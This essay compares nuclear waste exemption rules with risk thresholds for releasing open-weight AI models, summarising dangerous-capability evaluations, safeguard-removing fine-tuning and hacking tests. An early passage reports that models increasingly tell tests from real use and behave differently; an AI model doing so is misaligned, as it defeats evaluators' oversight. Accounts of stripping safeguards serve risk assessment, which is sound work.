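| Radioactivity of the material | Measured in samples | Score on tests of dangerous abilities | Measured |
| Who comes near it, how and for how long | Modelled | Help the model gives a person | Sometimes measured, usually inferred from scores |
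| Dose | Calculated from the two rows above | Added chance that someone carries out a harmful act | Guessed |
| Risk of cancer | Extrapolated from much larger doses | Harm if they succeed | Guessed from past events and scenarios |

For a truck driver carrying waste, most of the uncertainty is in the last row, because NRC staff can check every input to the dose estimate.

For an AI model, the uncertainty becomes serious in the second row. A test score describes the model, but how much the model helps also depends on who uses it. In a human uplift trial, researchers give the model to one group of volunteers but not to another and compare the results. This measures help directly, but only on tasks that are safe to assign. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to infer how much the model would help with the unsafe tasks.

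Developers also often leave unclear which attackers they have in mind, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). NRC reviewers name the driver, the landfill worker and the later resident before they calculate anything. Zhang proposes describing the attacker in advance too, by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This would make different tests easier to compare, but it would not show how many such attackers exist.

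Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, so even the test scores can mislead. Radiation measurements do not have this problem, because measuring concrete does not change the radiation it gives off.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, for example "worse than an expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols". A risk threshold limits the harm people expect from the model, for example "no more than one expected death a year". The NRC's few-millirem test works much like a risk threshold, because a single factor converts dose into risk.

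Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model without knowing anything about its future users. Bengio and colleagues noted that AI safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Two companies, xAI and Magic, set numerical limits on scores from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but these limits, though precise, do not measure how many people might get hurt.

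*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper that drew on nuclear regulation, recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when judging a model. The tables in the NRC's abandoned 2005 rule would have similarly converted dose into concentration, but nobody has a table that converts a model's biology score into expected deaths.

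Other guidance leaves the conversion to judgement. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate, and to track important risks even if they cannot yet measure them. This is sensible for managing a model, but a developer cannot show that an unmeasured risk is below a threshold.

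Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observed that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM family of open-weight models. They propose weighing four things together:

- where people will use the model;
- who might misuse it;
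- what a skilled attacker could make it do;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't monitor or block users. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much lower the level should be.

Outsiders may not know where a capability threshold lies. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, asked for clear criteria for the "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR could examine how OpenAI had produced its scores but could not check whether they fell below those thresholds.

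### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its probability. The subtraction leaves out harm that would have happened anyway.

The NRC makes a similar subtraction when it counts only the dose that a disposal adds to natural radiation. Instruments can measure natural radiation, but an AI developer has to estimate what attackers can already do and choose which existing tools to count. A comparison with other open-weight models shows whether the release adds to what anyone can already download. A comparison with hosted models is harder to interpret, because their developers can monitor users and refuse requests.

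*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the harms and benefits of releasing weights, lists six quantities that its calculation needs but nobody has measured. One covers the attackers who could act only if the public had easy access, and the harm they would do. The paper also distinguishes the gap between two models' release dates from the time an attacker would need to switch from one to the other. For example, an open-weight model might match a hosted model released four months earlier and still be the first such model available to a user who is blocked from the hosted one.

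### What OpenAI measured in gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate its marginal risk by fine-tuning it for harm and testing it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough of either to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI also trained the model to stop refusing requests, after which it complied with almost all unsafe ones and kept its general abilities.

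The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The table gives the main biology results.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after hostile training, compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
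|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 PhD-level experts | Worse | Clearly better |

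The model beat the expert score on the long answers but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Hostile training made little difference to gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. The model still scored below o3, and none of the models tested completed a simulated network attack without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. The chance of harm depends on the target as well as the score, because someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer could tolerate hundreds of failures, while someone breaking into a live system would risk detection.

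Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small. Their evidence supports this as a comparison between models but does not estimate harm. They did not give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and erred on the side of caution by overestimating what gpt-oss added.

Other errors could go the opposite way. The researchers acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model, and that most of their tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. Some results had margins of error of several percentage points, as large as some of the differences between models. The researchers also treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk, although if two models have the same score, the one that is easier to run or retrain could be more useful to an attacker.

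### Comparing Kimi K3 with open and closed models

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made a similar comparison in July 2026. They tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published the results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They compared the model with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, and with leading closed American models whose safeguards they had switched off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

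In one test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, which the leading closed models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

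How risky Kimi K3 looks depends heavily on the baseline. It was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of the models people could already download, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Neither comparison shows how many extra break-ins would follow from its release.

Evaluators sometimes express such gaps in months, but the estimate depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind the closed models on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its hacking abilities to those of a model from February 2026, but its overall abilities to those of one from December 2025. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, AISI found a five-month gap on short hacking tasks, while CAISI estimated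 a gap of about eight months in overall ability.

These results cover different abilities, so they do not contradict one another. But they give reviewers no single quantity to use as regulators use dose. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

The scores also leave out what an attack costs. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cheaper model could lead to more attacks even if each one were no more likely to succeed.

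### An illustrative estimate

A full estimate of the added harm would look something like this:

added deaths a year = attempts a year × added chance of success × deaths per success

The table applies this formula to biological attacks by people using a newly published model. Nobody has measured these inputs, so the ranges are only illustrations. The last column shows how the answer changes when one input varies while the other two stay at their middle values.

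| Input | Low | Middle | High | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Added chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Deaths per success | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 to 100 |

The middle values give one added death a year:

1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

The estimate ranges from 0.0001 deaths a year, or one every 10,000 years, with all three inputs at their low values to 10,000 deaths a year with all three at their high values. The highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest.

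The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so this exaggerates the uncertainty. Suppose that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, that the errors are independent, and that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. The combined 90 percent range then runs from about 0.004 to 280 deaths a year, which is still a factor of about 80,000. The average is about 360 deaths a year, above the top of that range, because a few very bad possibilities dominate the average. Whether a model fell below a threshold for average harm would therefore depend mostly on those possibilities, which people understand least.

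If a million people each received 1 mrem a year, the NRC's risk factor would predict half a death for each year of exposure. Suppose a regulator made this the limit on the harm a published model could add. The middle estimate of that harm is twice the limit, but the range extends from less than a hundredth of the limit to more than 500 times it, so the regulator could not tell whether the model had passed.

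Better tests of the model would reduce uncertainty only about the added chance of success. Even if researchers knew that this chance was exactly 1 in 1,000, the estimate could still be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000 deaths a year, because the number of attempts and the deaths per success would remain just as uncertain.

### A fixed amount of radioactivity

A waste shipment contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which limits the dose it can give. At the concentrations the NRC assumed, the 757,000 litres of water from Vermont Yankee held about 1.4 curies of tritium and 0.005 curies of cobalt-60. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) Nobody at the landfill can make that cobalt more radioactive, and about half of what remains decays every five years.

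Even an absurd scenario gives a modest result. Suppose people drank all of the water. Using the International Commission on Radiological Protection's standard factors for radioactivity that adults swallow, the five radionuclides named in the earlier table would give them a combined dose of about 300 person-rem. By the NRC's risk factor:

300 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.15 deaths

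This total would be the same whether a hundred or a million people shared the water. The eight truck drivers would together receive at most 0.025 person-rem, about 12,000 times less. Both estimates predict less than one death.

Model weights contain no comparable quantity that limits the harm. People can copy the file without using it up, and a successful biological attack could spread to people who have never used the model. Other things limit the harm, such as the attacker's skill, access to materials and the speed of the public health response, but a developer can't find these limits by examining the weights.

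### Radiation risk is also extrapolated

A supporter of risk thresholds for AI could reply that the NRC's risk estimate is also a guess. No study could detect the deaths from 1 mrem a year, and the linear no-threshold model is an assumption at such low doses. If regulators can accept an unobservable cancer risk, perhaps they should also accept an uncertain estimate for AI.

The reply is right about the last step in the waste calculation, but it doesn't undermine the earlier steps. Someone can take another sample of the water, measure the distance to the driver's seat and calculate the dose again. NRC staff repeated PG&E's main calculations and got nearly the same answers.

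The scientific dispute is mainly about one coefficient, the risk per rem. If the true coefficient is ten times the NRC's, the estimated risk of every small dose is ten times too low. A shipment that gives twice the dose still carries twice the risk, and a regulator could correct the error by making the limit ten times stricter. The coefficient is based on observed cancers. No similar record connects AI models' scores on biology tests with attacks, and learning how many people misused one model would not necessarily show how many will misuse the next.

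The NRC also has to guess how people will behave, so it calculates the dose in a bad case. OpenAI similarly tested a bad case for gpt-oss by training the model as an attacker might. The test showed roughly what the model could do if misused, but it could not establish the maximum harm, because OpenAI had no equivalent of the fixed amount of cobalt that limits the dose.

### Which models could pass now?

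Models weaker than those already free to download are the best candidates for a *de minimis* rule. An attacker who can get a better model at no greater cost has no reason to use the weaker one, so publishing the weaker model adds almost nothing to the chance that an attack succeeds. The developer then doesn't need to know how many attacks there will be or how many people each would kill.

This argument is a comparison, and test scores could not turn it into a numerical estimate. If the illustrative estimate uses its high values for attempts and deaths, the added chance that an attempt succeeds would have to be below 1 in 2 million to meet the limit of half a death a year. No practical test could measure so small a difference.

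For a fair comparison, the developer should test the model after hostile fine-tuning and check each dangerous ability separately, because a model that is weak at hacking may be strong in biology. It should also compare models that need similar equipment. Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary laptop, so a much weaker model that runs on one could still give some people abilities they did not have before.

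Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. Existing open-weight models are a safer baseline for comparison, because attackers can already use them without supervision. Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models at hacking, but it was still better than any model people could already download.

By this standard, gpt-oss was a borderline case in biology when OpenAI published it. Another open-weight model came close to it on most tests, but gpt-oss was clearly better at troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's decision to publish was defensible, but it rested on a judgement that this lead was too small to matter. Kimi K3 could not have met the standard for hacking in July 2026.

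A developer could not credibly claim that the risk is too small to matter for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous new ability, or for one that matches the best closed models. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The same month, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That is fair for the strongest models, but too pessimistic for a model that is plainly weaker than its free competitors. A developer might still argue for publishing one of the strongest models because of the good it would do.

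## What if a release turns out to be a mistake?

A mistaken release of radioactive waste does limited damage, because the amount of material is fixed and most of it decays. People can copy model weights and make the model more capable, so the damage from a mistaken release can grow over time. Developers can allow for this by leaving a safety margin below the level they consider dangerous, or by hosting a model for a while before releasing its weights. Both precautions have drawbacks, mainly for people who would have used the weights for good purposes.

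### Getting it back

Cleared material is hard to recall too. Workers could dig rubble out of a landfill, at some expense and some dose to themselves, but nobody could find every car and saucepan made from a batch of cleared steel. Unlike model weights, though, the steel can't be copied. A mill that melts it with clean scrap spreads the same radioactivity through more metal, so each kilogram gives a smaller dose.

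Radioactive decay also helps over time. The table gives the share of each main radionuclide in the Vermont Yankee water that will remain 30 years after the measurements.

| Radionuclide | Half-life | Share left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc-65 | 244 days | Almost none |
| Cobalt-60 | 5.3 years | 2% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 18% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 50% |
| Technetium-99 | About 211,000 years | Almost all |

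Technetium-99 is the exception, and long-lived radionuclides like it are one reason to run dose estimates as far as 1,000 years ahead.

Model weights do not decay, and copying does not degrade them. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues noted that a motivated person can still get it from someone who saved or reposted it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a hosted model, including limiting how fast people use it, investigating abuse, updating its safeguards and shutting it down, none of which the developer can do with a downloaded copy.

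Some mistakes appear only after other people have changed the model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* warned that standard tests often miss the damage. A hospital that trained a model to write medical notes might not notice that the model had stopped refusing dangerous requests. The original developer might find the problem and publish a corrected version, but could not make the hospital install it.

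### Gains after release

An attacker can improve a downloaded model very cheaply. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. With one try at each task, it solved 58 percent on average. The researchers then allowed the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, worth less than $36, and compared five ways an attacker could use it:

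- let the model try each task several times;
- let it take more steps in each try;
- have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
- fine-tune it on its own successful attempts at practice tasks;
- have it redesign the sequence of steps it follows.

Rewriting the instructions worked best. Within this budget, the success rate rose more than 40 percent above the baseline:

0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81

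The improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program. But a login page may lock after a few failures, which limits the number of tries, and the gains were smaller when the attacker had only one. The model was weak and the tasks were easy by today's standards, so a stronger model could gain more or less.

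Customers of a hosted model can also retry a task and rewrite their instructions, but the developer can see this and limit the number of tries. Someone with the weights can retry and rewrite without the developer seeing, and can also retrain the model. In the experiment, fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved the model's results on new tasks.

A developer can and should try all five methods before publishing a model, but it cannot test the model against methods that nobody has invented yet. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Someone could therefore apply a technique invented next year to a model published today.

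### Accident and intent

The NRC's dose scenarios describe people doing ordinary things, such as driving a truck or drilling a well. Even its "intruders" dig up the waste by accident. This is reasonable, because very low-level waste is nearly useless as a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency considers a cobalt-60 source dangerous at about 0.8 curies or more. The whole Vermont shipment held about 0.005 curies, so a thief would need about 160 such shipments and a way to extract the cobalt from the water.

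A model may be most valuable to people who would use it to do harm. Suppose a million people download one, and ten of them want to break into hospital computers. A random sample of 10,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance of missing all ten. The sample could show that nearly everyone used the model to write code and summarize documents without providing any information about the main danger.

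The ten are also likely to seek the model out. If a hosted service has closed someone's account, that person has a strong reason to download weights instead. They may not need the skill to remove the safeguards, because a professional team can do that once and post the altered model for everyone else, as Tse and colleagues pointed out.

The NRC handles differences between people by calculating the dose to the critical group. For a model, the equivalent is the attacker it would help most, who is probably not the most skilled. A person with a motive, some training and one missing ability could gain much more than a government hacking unit, which may already have better tools.

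### A lost source in Indonesia

A contamination case from 2025 shows how authorities find and contain radioactive material that has escaped control. The contamination apparently began with a lost source, and there is no sign in the published accounts that a regulator had approved the source's release.

In August 2025 the FDA found caesium-137 in a sample of frozen shrimp from Indonesia, at about 68 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram. Monitoring equipment at four American ports had detected the contamination, according to Consumer Reports' *What Is Really Going on With All This Radioactive Shrimp?* Kontan's *Chinese Executive Identified as Suspect in Indonesia's Caesium-137 Contamination Case* (2025) reported that Indonesia then began scanning the industrial estate where the shrimp came from. Officials traced the caesium to a steel plant about 1.5 miles from the shrimp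 factory.

Investigators think the plant melted scrap that contained caesium-137 and that the wind carried the dust. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer, told Consumer Reports that the "easiest explanation" was a medical or industrial device thrown away with scrap metal, although nobody had confirmed it. Specialists call such a device an orphan source, meaning a radioactive source that has escaped regulatory control or was never under it.

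The cleanup was large but manageable. VCCI's *Indonesia’s shrimp and clove export scare traced to domestic radioactive source* (2025) reported that contamination had reached 24 companies and that 22 plants were clean again by November. Nine of the 1,561 workers examined tested positive for exposure. The FDA blocked the exporter's shrimp. From 31 October, it also required certificates for shrimp and spices from the region, the first time it had used that power. Indonesia burned 5.7 tonnes of contaminated shrimp, according to The Star's *US once again recalls imported Indonesian shrimp over Cs-137 findings* (2025).

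The authorities stored more than 1,130 tonnes of contaminated scrap at the closed steel plant, but containment was imperfect. Police later arrested four people for allegedly stealing 200 kilograms of the scrap. One of the plant's security guards allegedly started the scheme, according to The Jakarta Post's *Four arrested for allegedly stealing radioactive scrap metal in Cikande* (2025).

The dose from the shrimp itself was tiny. Using the International Commission on Radiological Protection's standard factor for caesium-137 that adults swallow:

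68 becquerels/kg × 0.0013 mrem per becquerel ≈ 0.09 mrem per kg

A person would have to eat about 11 kilograms to receive 1 mrem. The reading was also far below the FDA's intervention level of 1,200 becquerels per kilogram. The authorities still had good reason to act, because they did not know how much caesium had escaped or whether more contaminated food was coming.

Material released under a mistaken approval would probably be much less radioactive than a lost medical source, so it would be less dangerous but also easier for a port monitor to miss. Investigators would at least have the licensee's records of the material and, if it went to a landfill, would know which one.

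Investigators of an AI-assisted attack have no equivalent of a radiation detector, and a hacked computer may contain no trace of the model that helped the attacker. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers embed identifying marks in their models, monitor altered versions posted publicly, and look for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. These methods could uncover some misuse, but an attacker who keeps a private copy and removes the marks could evade all of them.

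### Is hosted access much safer?

Supporters of open weights can reply that a mistaken release also helps defenders. A security team with its own copy can examine suspicious code without sending it to an outside company, and can keep working if a provider withdraws its service. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds unknown software flaws and reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But Big Sleep is Google's own tool, so the example supports the claim that AI helps defenders more than the claim that defenders need open weights.

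Defenders also have the harder job because, as Zhang put it, they have to guard every route against an attacker who needs only one successful exploit. Early polling of experts suggested that AI might favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

A particular model can become less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws it can find. This is the closest thing a model has to radioactive decay, but it doesn't happen on its own. People have to write and install the fixes, and a hospital may run outdated software for years. An attacker might also give the old model better tools and use it to find flaws it missed before.

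Weights kept private can still be stolen. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Thieves would also probably target the best models. Hosted models can cause harm even without theft, because users can evade their safeguards or, where the developer allows fine-tuning, weaken them by retraining. A hosted model therefore carries some of the same risk as a released one, but its developer can respond after discovering misuse.

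Withdrawing a model can also be a mistake. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described the order as "a secret letter issued without warning".

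Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called the shutdown reckless. It argued that such a control provides "friction and time" but not safety, because similar abilities were appearing in open-weight models that same week. The abrupt shutdown cut off defenders along with everyone else, so the objection to it is a good one. But by 1 July the government had agreed to let access resume. If the shutdown was a mistake, it lasted about three weeks, and no government could undo a mistaken publication of weights in the same way.

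### Leaving a margin

A developer could allow for later improvements by requiring a model to stay well below the danger level when it is published:

measured ability × expected later gain < danger level

Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers considered a success rate of 80 percent on the high school hacking tasks dangerous. Qwen2.5-Coder's 58 percent would pass without a margin. With a gain of 1.4 it would reach 81 percent and fail. To pass, a model would have to score below about 57 percent:

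80 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 57

A gain of 1.4 is probably too small to use as a real margin, because it reflects an attacker who spends $36, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss. A margin in test scores is also not a margin in harm, since a few extra points could make little difference or could give an attacker the one missing step.

The NRC's few-millirem test leaves such a large margin below the public dose limit that even the spreadsheet error at Humboldt Bay did not bring anyone's projected dose near the limit. Reviewers could rely on that margin because the radioactivity in the waste was fixed, but no margin for a model can be certain to cover techniques that do not exist yet.

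Developers can reduce the margin they need by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a user cannot simply reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues reported that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. An attacker can still give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search tool.

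A margin keeps some harmless models private. A clinic that cannot send patient records to another company's servers would lose a model it could have run itself. Researchers who need the weights to study how the model works would lose it too, as would people adapting it to a language that large developers neglect. A wider margin prevents more of these uses.

### Waiting before publication

The alternative is to host the model first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

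US nuclear rules let hospitals store some short-lived radioactive waste until their instruments can no longer detect its radiation above background, then throw it away as ordinary trash. Unlike the waste, a stored model doesn't become safer on its own, so the developer has to use the time to look for misuse, let outside testers fine-tune the model, and give software companies a chance to fix the flaws the model finds.

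Waiting is worthwhile if:

chance the model is dangerous × chance that waiting reveals it × harm avoided > benefit lost each month × months of waiting

In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and delaying its release has a 1 in 2 chance of revealing the danger in time to avoid $10 billion of harm. The delay would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, which would justify giving up as much as $50 million in benefits. If each month of delay cost $10 million, the developer should be willing to wait up to five months. The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm, which nobody can estimate well.

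For the same reason, the NRC can approve waste without a trial period: a mistake, though irreversible, would be small enough to tolerate. If the Vermont drivers' doses had been ten times the estimate, the extra exposure would have been about 0.23 person-rem. The NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200, so avoiding that exposure would have been worth about $1,200.

Waiting also has weaknesses. A careful attacker will avoid a service that keeps records, so several months without detected misuse are only weak evidence of safety. A competitor may publish an equally capable model in the meantime, which would remove most of the protection but leave the developer with the disadvantages of a late release. For a model like GLM-5.2, which was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, a six-month wait would roughly double the lag for users, including the security teams that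 wanted the model for defence.

For hacking, a waiting period is probably the better choice, because software companies can fix many flaws in a few months. It would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and public health systems take years to improve. A developer would need a wide safety margin for biological risks, even though that means withholding some models that would never have hurt anyone.

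## Can many small releases add up to a large risk?

Many small releases can add up to a large risk, but they do so differently for radioactive waste and AI models. Two identical waste shipments give people twice the total dose of one, whereas a second model that is no better than the first gives attackers almost nothing new. The risk from models grows through a long series of small improvements, each of which looks acceptable compared with the one before.

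### A limit on the total dose

Besides its limits on individual doses, the NRC's 1990 policy had a criterion for the collective dose to everyone exposed: 1,000 person-rem a year for each exempted practice. A million people who each receive 1 mrem reach it exactly:

1,000,000 people × 0.001 rem = 1,000 person-rem

1,000 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.5 deaths a year

The Commission wanted the calculated harm from any one practice to stay below one case a year. It thought that below that level, NRC staff and licensees should stop refining the estimate and spend their time on larger risks.

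Commissioner Curtiss wanted a criterion of 100 person-rem, the level that the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended. In his dissent, printed with the policy in the Federal Register, he noted that all the country's operating reactors together had given the public only about a tenth of the policy's criterion in 1986. He also considered a case in which the NRC exempted fifteen practices, each near the limit. The calculated toll would be 5 to 10 cases a year, which he thought unacceptable for risks that the NRC was declaring too small to regulate.

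Chairman Carr replied that the NRC had already exempted products with collective doses of about this size. Watches with tritium in their dial paint gave Americans 1,200 person-rem a year, smoke detectors 800, and thorium in gas lantern mantles 8,600. Carr treated these exemptions as acceptable to the public, but few people who bought a lantern can have known about its thorium. The three products together implied about five deaths a year by the NRC's own risk factor.

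Carr also cited a United Nations committee's conclusion that the most likely result of a few hundred person-rem is no deaths. This conclusion is correct for one practice but misleading when applied to many. At 1,000 person-rem, one practice has about a 61 percent chance of causing no deaths in a year. Fifteen such practices together have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of causing none.

Curtiss had found a real gap in the policy, which applied its criterion to each practice separately and set no limit on the collective dose from all of them. The NRC planned to watch for people exposed to several exempted practices and to review its exemptions periodically, but it did not decide in advance what total would be too high.

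### What counts as one practice

How strict a limit on each practice is depends on how broadly a practice is defined. The NRC defined a practice as an activity, or a set of similar and coordinated activities, with a given purpose and the potential to expose people to radiation. It intended to define practices broadly so that it would assess the whole effect of an exemption rather than one piece at a time.

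The policy also ruled out deliberately diluting or dividing material to escape controls. Otherwise, a company could mix contaminated soil with clean soil until the concentration was low enough, or present one large disposal as ten small ones, without removing any radioactivity.

Even so, the Commission had not decided how to apply the criterion to closing nuclear sites. Carr acknowledged that it might apply to decommissioning as a whole or to each site separately. If twenty sites each gave the public 900 person-rem a year, each would meet the criterion on its own, but together they would give 18,000 person-rem, or 9 calculated deaths, a year.

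Under today's case-by-case practice, NRC staff sometimes add doses together. For the Humboldt Bay waste, they checked the combined dose to one person who dug into material from three approvals. This protects a person who might be exposed several times, but it does not count the harm to many people who are each exposed once.

### Doses too small to count

When licensees calculated the collective dose under the 1990 policy, they could leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 mrem a year. Suppose that a product gave 300 million people 0.09 mrem each:

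300,000,000 people × 0.00009 rem = 27,000 person-rem

27,000 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 13.5 deaths a year

The official collective dose would have been zero. At 0.11 mrem each, it would have been 33,000 person-rem, or 33 times the criterion.

The Commission had practical reasons for the cut-off. Without it, a licensee might have to estimate doses of a thousandth of a millirem to very large numbers of people, and the results would look more certain and more important than they were. The risk to each person is also very small, about a 3 in a million extra chance of dying from cancer for someone who receives 0.09 mrem every year for 70 years. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements had recommended a cut-off ten times higher, at 1 mrem.

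However, the cut-off contradicts the linear model on which the Commission based the rest of the policy. Under that model, 27,000 person-rem causes the same number of deaths whether a few people share it or the whole country does. At the NRC's current value of $5,200 per person-rem, avoiding this dose would be worth about $140 million a year. A regulator would not normally ignore a benefit of that size just because each person's share was small.

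Carr's smoke detectors are a real example of the problem. If each person received 0.1 mrem, the cut-off, 8 million people would account for all 800 person-rem. Far more Americans than that lived with smoke detectors, so most of their doses were probably below the cut-off. Using the cut-off to save work is sensible when a practice reaches few people, but hard to defend when it reaches most of the country, because even a rough estimate of the total could be large enough to matter.

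### Five percent at a time

AI developers who judge each release by its marginal risk face a similar problem. Tse and colleagues, citing the report by Bengio and colleagues, warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial increase, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose that developers may publish a model if it adds no more than 5 percent to the risk from models that people can already download. Each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next:

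1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

After ten releases the risk is 63 percent higher, although no developer has broken the rule.

| Releases so far | Latest release compared with the one before | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

Nobody can measure a 5 percent change in risk, which makes the problem worse. A reviewer who treats every difference within a test's margin of error as zero is using a cut-off much like the NRC's. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test with a margin of error of 4 points, ten models in a row could each pass as "no clear difference" while the score rises by 30 points.

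The ability of the best available model for each kind of harm matters most, so counting releases would not solve this. If ten companies published equally capable models in the same month, the baseline would rise by about as much as if only one had. The later models might still add something by being cheaper or easier to run.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A moving baseline compares a new model with whatever people can download on the day of the decision, while a fixed baseline compares it with what they could download on some earlier date. If the rule in the example allowed a total rise of 20 percent from a fixed baseline, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would not.

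The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it blocks releases that change nothing. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is a good example. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open and closed models on an index of general ability. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December with a score of 323, which the best closed model had first reached 175 days earlier, in June. A rule that allowed nothing better than the best open-weight model of 1 June would therefore have blocked Ergo. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, had been free to download since 4 November. Keeping Ergo private would have withheld an American model from its users while attackers could already get a stronger one. (The index does not measure danger, so a real decision would need other tests.)

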